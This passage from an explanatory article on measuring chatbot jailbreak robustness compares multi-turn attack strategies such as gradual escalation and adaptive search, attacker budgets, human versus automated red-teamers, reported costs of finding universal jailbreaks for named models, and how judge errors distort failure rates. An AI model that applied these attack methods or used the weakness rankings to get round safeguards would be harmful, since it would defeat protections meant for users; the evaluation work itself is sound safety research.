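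Reweighting also can't make up for a lack of tests. If a category accounts for half of real attempts but has only six runs, and about half of them fail, that category alone gives the overall rate a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Reweighting doesn't fix unrealistic scenarios within a category either. If the self-harm tests simulate an expert on jailbreaks, they won't show how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager.

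A regulator might prefer to weight categories by how much harm a breach could do. Steel and colleagues point out that the categories with the most breaches didn't have the most dangerous content. The successful deepfake and bullying attacks mostly produced material of limited use, such as a pointer to a tool, while some self-harm replies contained information a user could act on directly. Weighting by severity would give those replies more influence, but people would reasonably disagree about the weights.

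If evaluators publish the number of failures and attempts in each category, they don't have to choose one set of weights for everybody. A school could focus on self-harm and bullying, and a company that builds on the API could use the mix it expects from its own customers. Category results can also show when the weights don't affect which model ranks better. If one model has a lower true failure rate than another in every category, it will have a lower overall rate under any mix applied to both.

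## How much do the attack method and the attacker's budget change the result?

Even with the scenarios fixed, the failure rate depends on the attack method and how long the attacker may keep trying. When Zhang and colleagues compared five attacks under equal conditions, the success rates on any one model differed by 18 to 50 percentage points. The success rate of any one attack varied by 9 to 49 points across four models, so the choice of attack mattered about as much as the choice of model.

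In Cisco's study of closed models, rates varied far more between models than between strategies, which suggests that the attack matters much less. But Cisco ran all its strategies with the same testing software, whereas the five attacks in *MT-JailBench* are separate programs designed by different research teams. Cisco also tested 15 models, compared with four in *MT-JailBench*, which makes large gaps between models more likely.

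### Four ways to run an attack

In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with something harmless and moves towards the forbidden goal a little at a time, taking each reply into account. In a planned sequence, the attacker writes all the messages before the conversation starts and sends them in order. In an adaptive search, an attacker model tries several lines of conversation, scores the replies and uses its remaining messages on the most promising ones. Human attackers improvise and may mix all of these approaches in one conversation.

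Because these families overlap, experimenters usually describe an attack by its settings: whether it writes messages in advance or in response to replies, whether it follows one plan or picks from several, and what it does after a refusal. Retries and restarts use extra messages, so attacks that rely on them should lose the most effectiveness when the budget is small.

### Ten messages or fifty

Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3, using 159 forbidden goals from HarmBench. Under the generous budget, each attack used its designers' published settings, with up to 50 messages to the target model. Under the tight budget, each attack got at most ten messages and three retries per turn, and couldn't restart after failing.

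The table gives the share of goals breached on GPT-5. Each attack comes with its own judge, and some judges are lenient, so the last two columns count a goal only if three different judges all marked it as breached.

| Attack | Family | Generous, own judge | Tight, own judge | Generous, three judges | Tight, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | Planned sequence | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
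| Foot-in-the-Door | Planned sequence | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | Adaptive search | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | Planned sequences, several plans | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | Gradual escalation | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

When each attack was scored by its own judge, the attacks that depend on retries lost the most under the tight budget. Averaged over the four models, ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 29 points, X-Teaming's by 23 and Chain of Attack's by 20. Foot-in-the-Door's fell by only 4 points, and Crescendo's rose by 1. Crescendo's largest gain was 5 points, on GPT-4o. A smaller budget shouldn't help an attacker, so this gain is probably noise, and it gives a rough idea of how much these rates can vary by chance.

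The budget also changed which attack did better. Under the three-judge rule, X-Teaming beat Crescendo on all four models with the generous budget, by 7 to 19 points. With the tight budget, Crescendo led by 4 to 8 points on three models, and X-Teaming kept its lead only on GPT-5. With 159 goals, some of the smaller leads could be due to chance, but the shift toward Crescendo under the tight budget is unlikely to be, because it appeared on every model.

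The tight budget is better for comparing attacks because all attacks get the same limit, whereas under the generous budget each attack gets whatever its designers chose. But the tight budget isn't necessarily better for judging how safe a model is. Ten messages might be realistic for a curious teenager, but someone who badly wants the answer can send hundreds, as the GAO investigators apparently did.

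### Which part of an attack matters most

To find out why some attacks work better than others, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other attacks, one at a time. The success rate fell substantially when they replaced the part that writes the messages. Changing how the attack repairs a failed message, or when it retries or restarts, had a smaller effect.

Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under equal conditions, both use the previous reply to generate each message, which may be why their messages work better. The experiment covered only some of the possible combinations, though, because it kept the best version of each part before varying the next. The effects might have been larger or smaller with a different starting point.

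If the writing matters this much, two tests that both report "gradual escalation, 20 turns" could give very different results when different attacker models write the messages. A tester who wants others to be able to interpret the rate should name the attacker model and version as well as the strategy.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of adding variety over repeated runs. One repeated a single general plan and let randomness vary the messages, while the other used a different plan for each run. The single plan reached a high success rate within a few runs. The varied plans improved more slowly but eventually did about as well. Because the gap between the two methods depends on the number of runs, plotting the success rate against the budget is more informative than reporting it at one arbitrary limit.

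### The best setting and all the others

Most attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often publish the success rate for only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting two more numbers. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the average:

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

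It is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of prompts that at least one setting breached:

$$\text{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v} S(v)\right|}{|P|},$$

where $S(v)$ is the set of prompts breached with setting $v$ and $P$ is the full set of prompts.

Suppose a tester tries three settings on five goals:

| Setting | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | ASR |
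|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Breach | Breach | Breach | – | – | 60% |
| B | – | – | Breach | Breach | – | 40% |
| C | – | Breach | – | – | – | 20% |

The best rate is 60% and the mean is 40%, so the VSM is $(60-40)/60 \approx 0.33$. At least one setting breached each of the first four goals, so the UC is 80%. If setting B had breached goals 1 and 2 instead, all three success rates and the VSM would be the same, but the UC would be only 60%. A reader therefore can't work out the UC from the success rate of each setting. The researchers have to publish which goals each setting breached, or at least how many different goals the settings breached altogether.

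Maple and his co-authors measured both quantities for two attacks on small open models, using 100 HarmBench prompts. In the first attack, an attacker model rewrites its message after each failure. They tested three sets of instructions, each with a limit of one, two or three rounds, for a total of nine settings. The second attack disguises the request in an encoding and had 36 settings. The two measures apply equally well to turn limits and retries, although neither attack builds up a conversation the way gradual escalation does.

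| Attack | Target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Encoding | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Encoding | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Encoding | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The last row is the most worrying for a defender. The encoding attack got 43% of the prompts past Llama with at least one setting. The best single setting got only 17% through, which on its own would make Llama look fairly resistant.

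The VSM depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. On Qwen, 24 of the 36 encoding settings never succeeded. Leaving them out would triple the mean to about 21% and lower the VSM from 0.86 to 0.59, even though the attack would be the same. The UC would still be 85%, because settings that never work add nothing to it. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to list every setting they tested, which at least lets readers see which settings went into the average.

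The UC has a different problem because every extra setting is also an extra attempt. With one round each, the three sets of instructions breached 19%, 17% and 24% of the prompts on Mistral, and together they breached 48%. We would expect three independent attempts with those success rates to breach $1 - 0.81 \times 0.83 \times 0.76 \approx 49\%$. The figures for Qwen are almost as close, at 66% observed and 68% expected.

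Maple and colleagues conclude that different instructions breach different prompts. That is true of these runs, but some of the difference could be luck. The instructions may well complement each other, because some prompts are usually harder than others, so repeats of the same instructions would overlap more than unrelated attempts do. Running the best set of instructions three times would show whether repeats also reach 48%.

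One objection to both measures is that a real attacker would use the best setting, so the best rate is the one to report. Maple and colleagues reply that an attacker can try several settings, and that the best one misses prompts the others would breach. This supports using the UC to measure the worst case, but it does little to justify the VSM. An attacker who knows which setting works has no reason to use the rest, so the average is of little use to a defender.

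The VSM is more useful for comparing attacks across papers. An attack with a best rate of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 has a mean of 16%, while one with a best rate of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 has a mean of 40%. The second would be the safer choice for a tester who can't tune the settings. We don't know how large these differences are for the big commercial models, which Maple and colleagues left out because so many runs would have been expensive.

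### What people find that programs miss

The 2024 study in which Scale AI's human testers attacked four defences is still a useful example of how much the result depends on the attacker. All four defences changed the model itself and used no separate filters. Li and colleagues published 537 of the study's successful conversations, which averaged between five and six messages each. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below.

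| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers | Minutes per successful attack | Estimated minutes per breach, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 | 42 |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% | 16.5 | 29 |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 | 27 |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 | 17 |

The best single automated attack succeeded even less often, at under 6% on every defence except DERTA. Cygnet had the lowest automated success rate of the four defences, but people breached it more often than they breached RR. Cygnet's 0% automated rate comes from its developers' own tests, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing human and automated rates too closely because the set-ups differed. Still, a developer who relied on the automated results might have chosen Cygnet over RR, even though people find Cygnet easier to get past.

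Li and colleagues also found that a lower attack success rate didn't necessarily mean a longer average time to a successful attack. RR was the hardest to breach, yet successful attacks on it took less time on average than those on Cygnet or LAT. But these averages exclude the time testers spent on failed attacks.

Suppose an attacker breaches one chatbot on all ten goals, taking 15 minutes each time. On a second chatbot, two goals take five minutes each and the other eight hold out until the attacker gives up after 30. The average successful attack takes 15 minutes on the first chatbot and only five on the second, even though the second is much harder to breach. Dividing all the time spent by the number of breaches avoids this:

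$$\text{time per breach} = \frac{\text{total attack time, including failures}}{\text{number of breaches}}.$$

This gives 15 minutes for the first chatbot and $(2 \times 5 + 8 \times 30)/2 = 125$ minutes for the second.

The estimates in the table come from applying the same formula to the Scale AI results, assuming that each unbroken goal took one full 30-minute attempt. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because a second or third tester sometimes tried as well. This measure ranks the four defences in the same order as success rate does, so the mismatch that Li and colleagues noticed may come entirely from leaving out the failures.

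In another part of the study, testers spent nearly all their time on failed attempts. They were trying to recover dangerous biology knowledge from a model that developers had trained to forget it, and they had no time limit. The average successful attempt took 20.5 minutes, but the whole exercise took 240 hours and recovered answers to about 22 of 43 questions, or nearly 11 hours per answer. None of the testers had technical experience in biosecurity, and an expert might have been much faster.

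### Measuring effort in hours and dollars

The main result of more recent tests is how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes expert attempts to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

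Both jailbreaks worked about equally well once the expert had them, so success rates alone would have made the two systems look equally weak and hidden the most important difference between them.

However, the two times measure somewhat different things. The ten minutes were spent finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the seven hours were spent inventing a new jailbreak. Whoever discovered the public weakness may have worked on it for days, and if somebody publishes the new jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes. Time to first breach therefore depends on which attacks are public on the day of the test, and it can drop suddenly without any change to the model.

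We also can't infer much about the whole industry from a comparison of two systems. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the time needed to find them varied widely between companies. It also varied within a single model, which could be well defended on biology but much weaker on other subjects.

In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of the same kind of effort. It built software that automatically recombines the components of known jailbreaks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. For each model, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks.

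Finding an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyber attacks alone, $24 was enough for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its software would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and puts in little thought. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models, so a skilled attacker might pay much less. Someone without the software would first have to build it. The difference between $58 and $14,000 is still large enough to be informative, since all four models faced the same attacks.

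When no attack succeeds, the hours spent give only a lower limit on the average time a breach takes. By the rule of three, if every hour of work has the same chance of success and $T$ hours produce no breach, that average could be as low as $T/3$. The 4,720 hours of unsuccessful attacks on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are therefore compatible with an average of about 1,600 hours per universal jailbreak, which is a lot for one person but not for a large group. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful here, because the participants averaged less than 12 hours each, and somebody who worked for months might learn things that nobody can learn in 12 hours.

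Prizes are another way to buy effort. Some developers pay outsiders who find ways around their safeguards. Gray Swan, the security company that helped test Fable 5.1, runs public contests, which it relaunched in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of a contest held that November. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and produced 157,308 breaches, a success rate of 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, produced any breaches, and they averaged 133 each. The 2.8% combines many people who had no success with a smaller group who succeeded repeatedly, perhaps by reusing what had worked before, so it doesn't describe a typical participant.

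### When one success is enough

The contest ranked models by breaches per message. If every message has the same chance $p$ of success, an attacker needs $1/p$ messages on average to get a breach. The hardest model to breach, GPT-6.1 Terra, had a rate of 0.3%, or one breach in about 330 messages. The easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had a rate of 11.4%, or one in about nine.

Converting an average success rate into an expected number of messages can give a badly wrong answer if some goals are much harder than others. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of success on half the goals and a 0.1% chance on the other half. The average rate is about 5%, which suggests that a breach takes 20 messages, but the easy goals take ten on average and the hard ones take 1,000. For an attacker who will accept any forbidden answer, the relevant figure is ten. If the attacker needs one particular answer and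 it is a hard one, neither the attacker nor a defender can use the 5% average to estimate how many messages it will take.

The effort needed to break a safeguard is more informative than the failure rate when a single breach would do serious damage and the attacker can keep trying. A person who wants instructions for a weapon needs them only once, and getting 99 refusals first does little to stop them unless the company notices and closes the account. The failure rate is more informative for harms that build up over many ordinary conversations, such as bullying messages, because most users will give up after a refusal or two.

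In 2026 a single jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. Anthropic's Fable 5 later returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If the technique still worked 1% of the time, an attacker would need about 100 independent attempts on average to succeed. How serious an obstacle that is depends on how quickly the company detects the attempts. The 99% figure covers only the technique Anthropic already knew about.

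Hours spent and success rates don't measure how much a breach gives the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the proposal to CVSS, the standard scale for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities. Under such a scheme, a jailbreak that takes a week to find but works for anyone who pastes it in could rank as more severe than one that takes an hour and works on a single harmless-looking request.

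### What rates are still good for

Success rates are much better than attacker effort for checking whether a new version of a model is safer than the last one, provided that the attacks, the budget and the judge stay the same. Effort is expensive to measure, and the test is hard to repeat fairly because an expert who has broken one version knows where to start on the next.

Automated tests can also cover far more models. Gray Swan has run its chemical and biological safeguard tests on 54 models. GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4% of attempts on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another fixed test on 1 December, which checks whether models continue to refuse under common attack techniques. It is part of an index that also rewards models for answering harmless questions.

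A fixed set of goals makes small improvements easier to detect. Suppose an old version of a chatbot fails on 40 goals out of 200 and a new one fails on 24. If the two versions were tested on different goals, the drop of 16 would be about 2.2 standard errors. If they were tested on the same goals, the tester can ignore those where the result didn't change. Say the new version fixed 22 failures and introduced six. The standard error is then about $\sqrt{22+6} \approx 5.3$, so the same drop is about 3 standard errors, which is much stronger evidence of a real improvement.

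In Zhang and colleagues' tests with the tight budget and three judges, GPT-5 had the lowest failure rate of the four models under all five attacks, so the choice of attack did not change which model ranked as most robust. The order of the other three models was less stable, and the human results for Cygnet and RR show that a ranking based on automated attacks may not hold when people carry out the attacks.

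The main weakness of a fixed test is that developers can train a model or a filter on its attacks. The failure rate will then fall even if slightly different attacks work as well as ever. Gray Swan makes this harder by keeping its test items private and using its contests to collect new attacks. But whenever testers add new attacks, they also need to retest older models. Otherwise a safer model could get a worse score than its predecessor just because it faced a harder test.

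## Who decides that a reply counts as a failure, and how often are they wrong?

A judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a language model with scoring instructions or a person. Each makes different mistakes, and if a judge is wrong more often about one attack or model than another, its errors can reverse the result of comparing them.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest method, keyword matching, searches a reply for common refusal phrases and records a breach if it finds none. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to write an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent but instead warned parents to keep it away from children. The warning contained none of the listed phrases, so the keyword judge counted it as a breach. Keyword matching can also miss a real breach if the model apologises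 and then complies.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. It takes little compute to run, but it may do badly on replies unlike its training examples, such as the garbled text that some attacks produce. A general-purpose language model can also judge replies if the tester gives it the request, the reply and a rubric (written scoring instructions). Human experts can check whether the instructions in a reply would work, but they are slow and expensive.

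Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared nine automated judges with human raters. Five labellers rated 1,361 replies that four target models gave to forbidden requests made with 17 jailbreak methods. The researchers treated the median human rating as correct and put all scores on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). The table shows five of the nine judges. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matches the human ranking, from −1 (the exact reverse) to 1 (a perfect match).

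| Judge | Average bias | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT classifier | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.90 |
| Language model with StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.85 |

Keyword matching overstated harm by almost half the scale and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from people. OpenAI's tool looks tolerable overall only because most of the replies were harmless. On replies that people rated above 0, its average error was 0.761. The rubric had the lowest error, but Souly and colleagues designed both the rubric and the comparison. It's reassuring that HarmBench's classifier, from a different team, did nearly as well.

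Human labellers also make mistakes. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, reviewers who couldn't see either verdict rechecked 84 replies on which the automated judge and the first human labeller had disagreed. They changed the human label in 18 cases, so about a fifth of the judge's apparent errors were really the labellers'. This check couldn't catch replies that the judge and the first labeller had both got wrong.

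Human judges also need a criterion. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of safety judges, malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful if the model was clearly trying to comply. GAO's investigators asked experts whether the chatbots' attack plans would work. The same faulty instructions could therefore count as a breach in the first study but not in the second.

### How the StrongREJECT score works

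The McGill auditors scored replies with the StrongREJECT rubric's formula, $(1-r)(s+c-2)/8$, where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for specificity and convincingness. To reach their threshold of 0.75, a reply that isn't a refusal needs ratings that add up to at least 8. Nguyen and colleagues used the same score but counted anything above 0.5 as a breach. A reply rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625, so it would be a breach in their study but not in McGill's. The original rubric doesn't set a threshold, so testers who report using StrongREJECT also need to report their cutoff.

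Under the rubric, the judge must give the higher rating when in doubt, which pushes failure rates up. The judge must also treat a reply with no useful information as a refusal. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, and a judge that checks only for refusals would count even useless replies as successful attacks. Souly and colleagues tested for this decline on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so that a jailbreak could affect only the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to do the most damage to Dolphin's answers and to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

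### How one attack scored both 96.0% and 2.7%

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, including the translation attack, on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They judged the replies in three ways, with the keyword list, a larger Qwen3 model using the StrongREJECT rubric, and a trained classifier. The table gives the share of the 150 combinations of request and model that each judge counted as breaches.

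| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by an attacker model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Computer-optimised suffixes | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
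| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The translation attack scored well under keyword matching partly because replies that only translated the request back into English counted as successes. The attack also tried each request in four languages and was counted as successful if any one reply lacked a listed refusal phrase. Machine translation may also have changed the wording of some real refusals so that they no longer matched the list.

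The choice of judge changed which attack looked best. Keywords ranked translation first and persuasion seventh, while the rubric ranked persuasion first and translation last. The judges differed in more than strictness, since the classifier counted far more translation breaches than the rubric did but none for fictional scenarios, where the rubric counted 56.

Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these results and hadn't separately checked how accurately Qwen3 applied the rubric. The untranslated requests are strong evidence that the keyword judge was wrong about the translation attack, but there is no comparable evidence about which judge was right on fictional scenarios.

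In a second experiment, the ranking of two attacks reversed even though the rubric judge stayed the same. On Vicuna, repeated rewording had scored 64% and fictional scenarios 32%. The researchers then limited each attack to five candidate replies per request, which raised the fictional attack's allowance from one reply to five and cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one. Under this limit, fictional scenarios scored 66% and rewording 16%.

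When the researchers sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times, the success rate was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. It was about 42% when a reader judged the replies by hand. The rubric came closest to that figure, which is the study's best evidence for it, although the reader had no formal criterion.

### Same question, different model

Asking different judge models the same question doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. Davis and colleagues asked three small language models whether each reply complied with the request, yes or no. For one attack on an older Qwen model, the reported success rate was 6% with Qwen 3.5 as the judge, 10% with Ministral 3 and 88% with Gemma 4. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the judges scored different sets of replies, and some of the 82-point gap may come from differences between the runs.

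The same judges also scored a fixed set of replies that people had labeled. Gemma wrongly reported a breach on 38% of generic refusals, and Qwen on 3%. But Qwen missed 74% of the replies that substantially complied, while Gemma missed 30%. An audit with Qwen as the judge could make a model look safe mostly because Qwen missed its failures.

The spread for the same attack fell to 28 points with the StrongREJECT rubric and to 12 with a new method that Davis and colleagues propose. In their method, a language model sees only the reply and infers what request it answers. The judge then checks whether this inferred request matches the original better than a set of similar decoys does. The method almost never counted a refusal as a breach, but it missed many real breaches, so the failure rates it produces tend to be too low.

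All three judges were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may agree more. But judges built specifically for safety can also disagree widely. In *MultiBreak*, two recent ones gave success rates that differed by about 30% for each of two target models.

### Do three judges help?

*ADVERSA* used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as both targets and judges. Each target faced five conversations of up to ten turns, one for each forbidden goal. All three judges scored every reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a conversation counted as a breach if at least two of them gave the same reply a 4 or 5.

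Four of the 15 conversations ended in a breach, and all three judges agreed on each one. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which didn't affect the failure rate. For instance, GPT-5.2 turned down a request for a phishing email but acknowledged the security context. Gemini gave this reply a 2, and the other two judges gave it a 1.

These results give almost no evidence about which model is safest. Claude failed in two of five conversations and the other two models in one of five each, but the Wilson intervals for those rates overlap widely, at 12% to 77% and 4% to 62%. The attacker model also refused to write three of its messages to Gemini, which made Gemini's test slightly easier.

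The study had no human labels to check the verdicts against, so even unanimous ones could be wrong. The judges saw only the latest reply, so they could have missed a harmful answer that the target spread over several turns. Each model also helped judge itself, and 15 conversations are too few to show whether that affected its scores.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives better evidence on whether agreement means accuracy. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and used StrongREJECT's classifier to pick out replies that looked harmful. People labelled 6,642 of those replies and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper gives the correct counts but swaps the percentages.) Four other classifiers did only slightly better than guessing on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

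The "coin flip" in the title applies to difficult cases. The sample left out every reply that the first classifier had passed, including most of the plain refusals, which are usually easy to judge. The classifiers would probably have been much more accurate on a complete set of replies. Nobody labelled the replies that the first classifier passed, so the study can't show how many breaches that classifier missed.

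Requiring several judges to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses, and in *MT-JailBench* it sharply lowered some success rates. If three judges each caught 90% of breaches independently, all three would agree on only 73% of them. Independent judges would almost never all raise the same false alarm, but real judges often make the same mistakes, so requiring agreement prevents fewer false alarms in practice.

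### What judge errors do to the failure rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true failure rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real breaches it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless conversations it flags by mistake. Real breaches then contribute $\text{TPR}\times\alpha$ to the reported rate, and the remaining conversations contribute $\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$. On average, the reported rate is

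$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Both systems truly fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the first scores 60% and the second 46%. These figures imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% for the first system, and 76% and 16% for the second. The judge makes mistakes equally often on both, but they are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second.

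Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual refusals as compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. Some attacks add nonsense text that makes the target reply incoherently, and judges may misclassify those replies too.

In a multi-turn test, the error rates in the formula have to apply to whole conversations. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies and its errors were independent, it would flag about 18% of harmless conversations with 20 replies.

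### When most flagged cases are false

Even an accurate judge can be misleading when breaches are rare. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are real breaches, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% per conversation. In 100,000 conversations, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breaches | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
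| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The measured failure rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the flagged conversations are harmless. Yet the judge classifies 99% of all conversations correctly, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates how selective a test must be for half of its flags to be correct. If 1% of cases are real, the true positive rate has to be at least 99 times the false positive rate. At 0.1%, by the same calculation, it has to be at least 999 times as high. The judge in the example has a ratio of 90.

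Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the same judge can overstate low failure rates and understate high ones. For the judge in the example, false alarms and misses cancel out at a true failure rate of about 9%. There are more false alarms than misses below that rate, and fewer above it.

### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

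$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

In the example, this is $(1.089\%-1\%)/(90\%-1\%) = 0.1\%$, which is the true failure rate. Epidemiologists have long used this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language model judges, with the TPR and FPR estimated from a set of replies that people have also labelled. The confidence interval should reflect the uncertainty in those estimates as well as in the chatbot test itself.

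At low failure rates, a small error in the estimated FPR can greatly distort the corrected rate. If the tester in the example thought the FPR was 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, twice the true value. At 1.1%, it would be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the corrected rate is negative whenever the measured rate is below the assumed FPR. To estimate an FPR of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations.

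The correction also becomes unstable when the TPR is close to the FPR, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If they are equal, the judge flags breaches and harmless conversations equally often, and no calculation can recover the true rate.

The judge's error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, correcting each system's rate with the judge's error rates for that system brings both back to 50%. If the tester instead used the judge's average error rates for both, a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%, the corrected rates would be about 62% and 38%, and the false gap between the systems would grow from 14 points to 23.

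Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates differed between two models in real data on their answers to test questions. In biology, one judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 0.09 on one model's answers but by 0.38 on the other's. Applying the same error rates to both models in that subject could produce a confident result that ranked the wrong model higher. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model before applying the same error rates to both.

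The correction can also fail when the judge's error rates differ between the fixed set of replies and the attack, as in the results from Davis and colleagues. Gemma flagged about 70% of the breaches in the fixed set, but its verdicts gave an 88% success rate in the attack. A TPR of 70% and any lower FPR would put the corrected rate above 100%, so Gemma's error rates must have been different on the replies from the attack, perhaps because Gemma had helped to guide it.

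Given these problems, it's sensible to publish the corrected rate alongside the raw one. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, does this for a judge that flags too often. Its main results are a lower bound, which counts only violations that software can verify, and an uncorrected estimate, which adds the judge's flags. It uses the corrected estimate to check how much judge error might matter.

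### What human review can and can't fix

When breaches are rare, people can realistically check every flagged conversation. In the example, checking 1,089 conversations at five minutes each would take about 91 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for all 100,000. If the true failure rate were 35%, the same judge would flag about 32,000 conversations, which would take about 2,700 hours to check.

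If the reviewers make no mistakes, they will throw out the 999 false alarms and confirm 90 breaches. The tester then knows, without estimating the FPR, that the failure rate in this test was at least 0.09%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) similarly argues that once people check every flag from an automated scanner, false positives do little damage unless they are very common, and the share of real cases the scanner finds matters most.

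Reviewing flags can't reveal the ten breaches the judge missed. They are among 98,911 other conversations, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would have about a 10% chance of including at least one breach.

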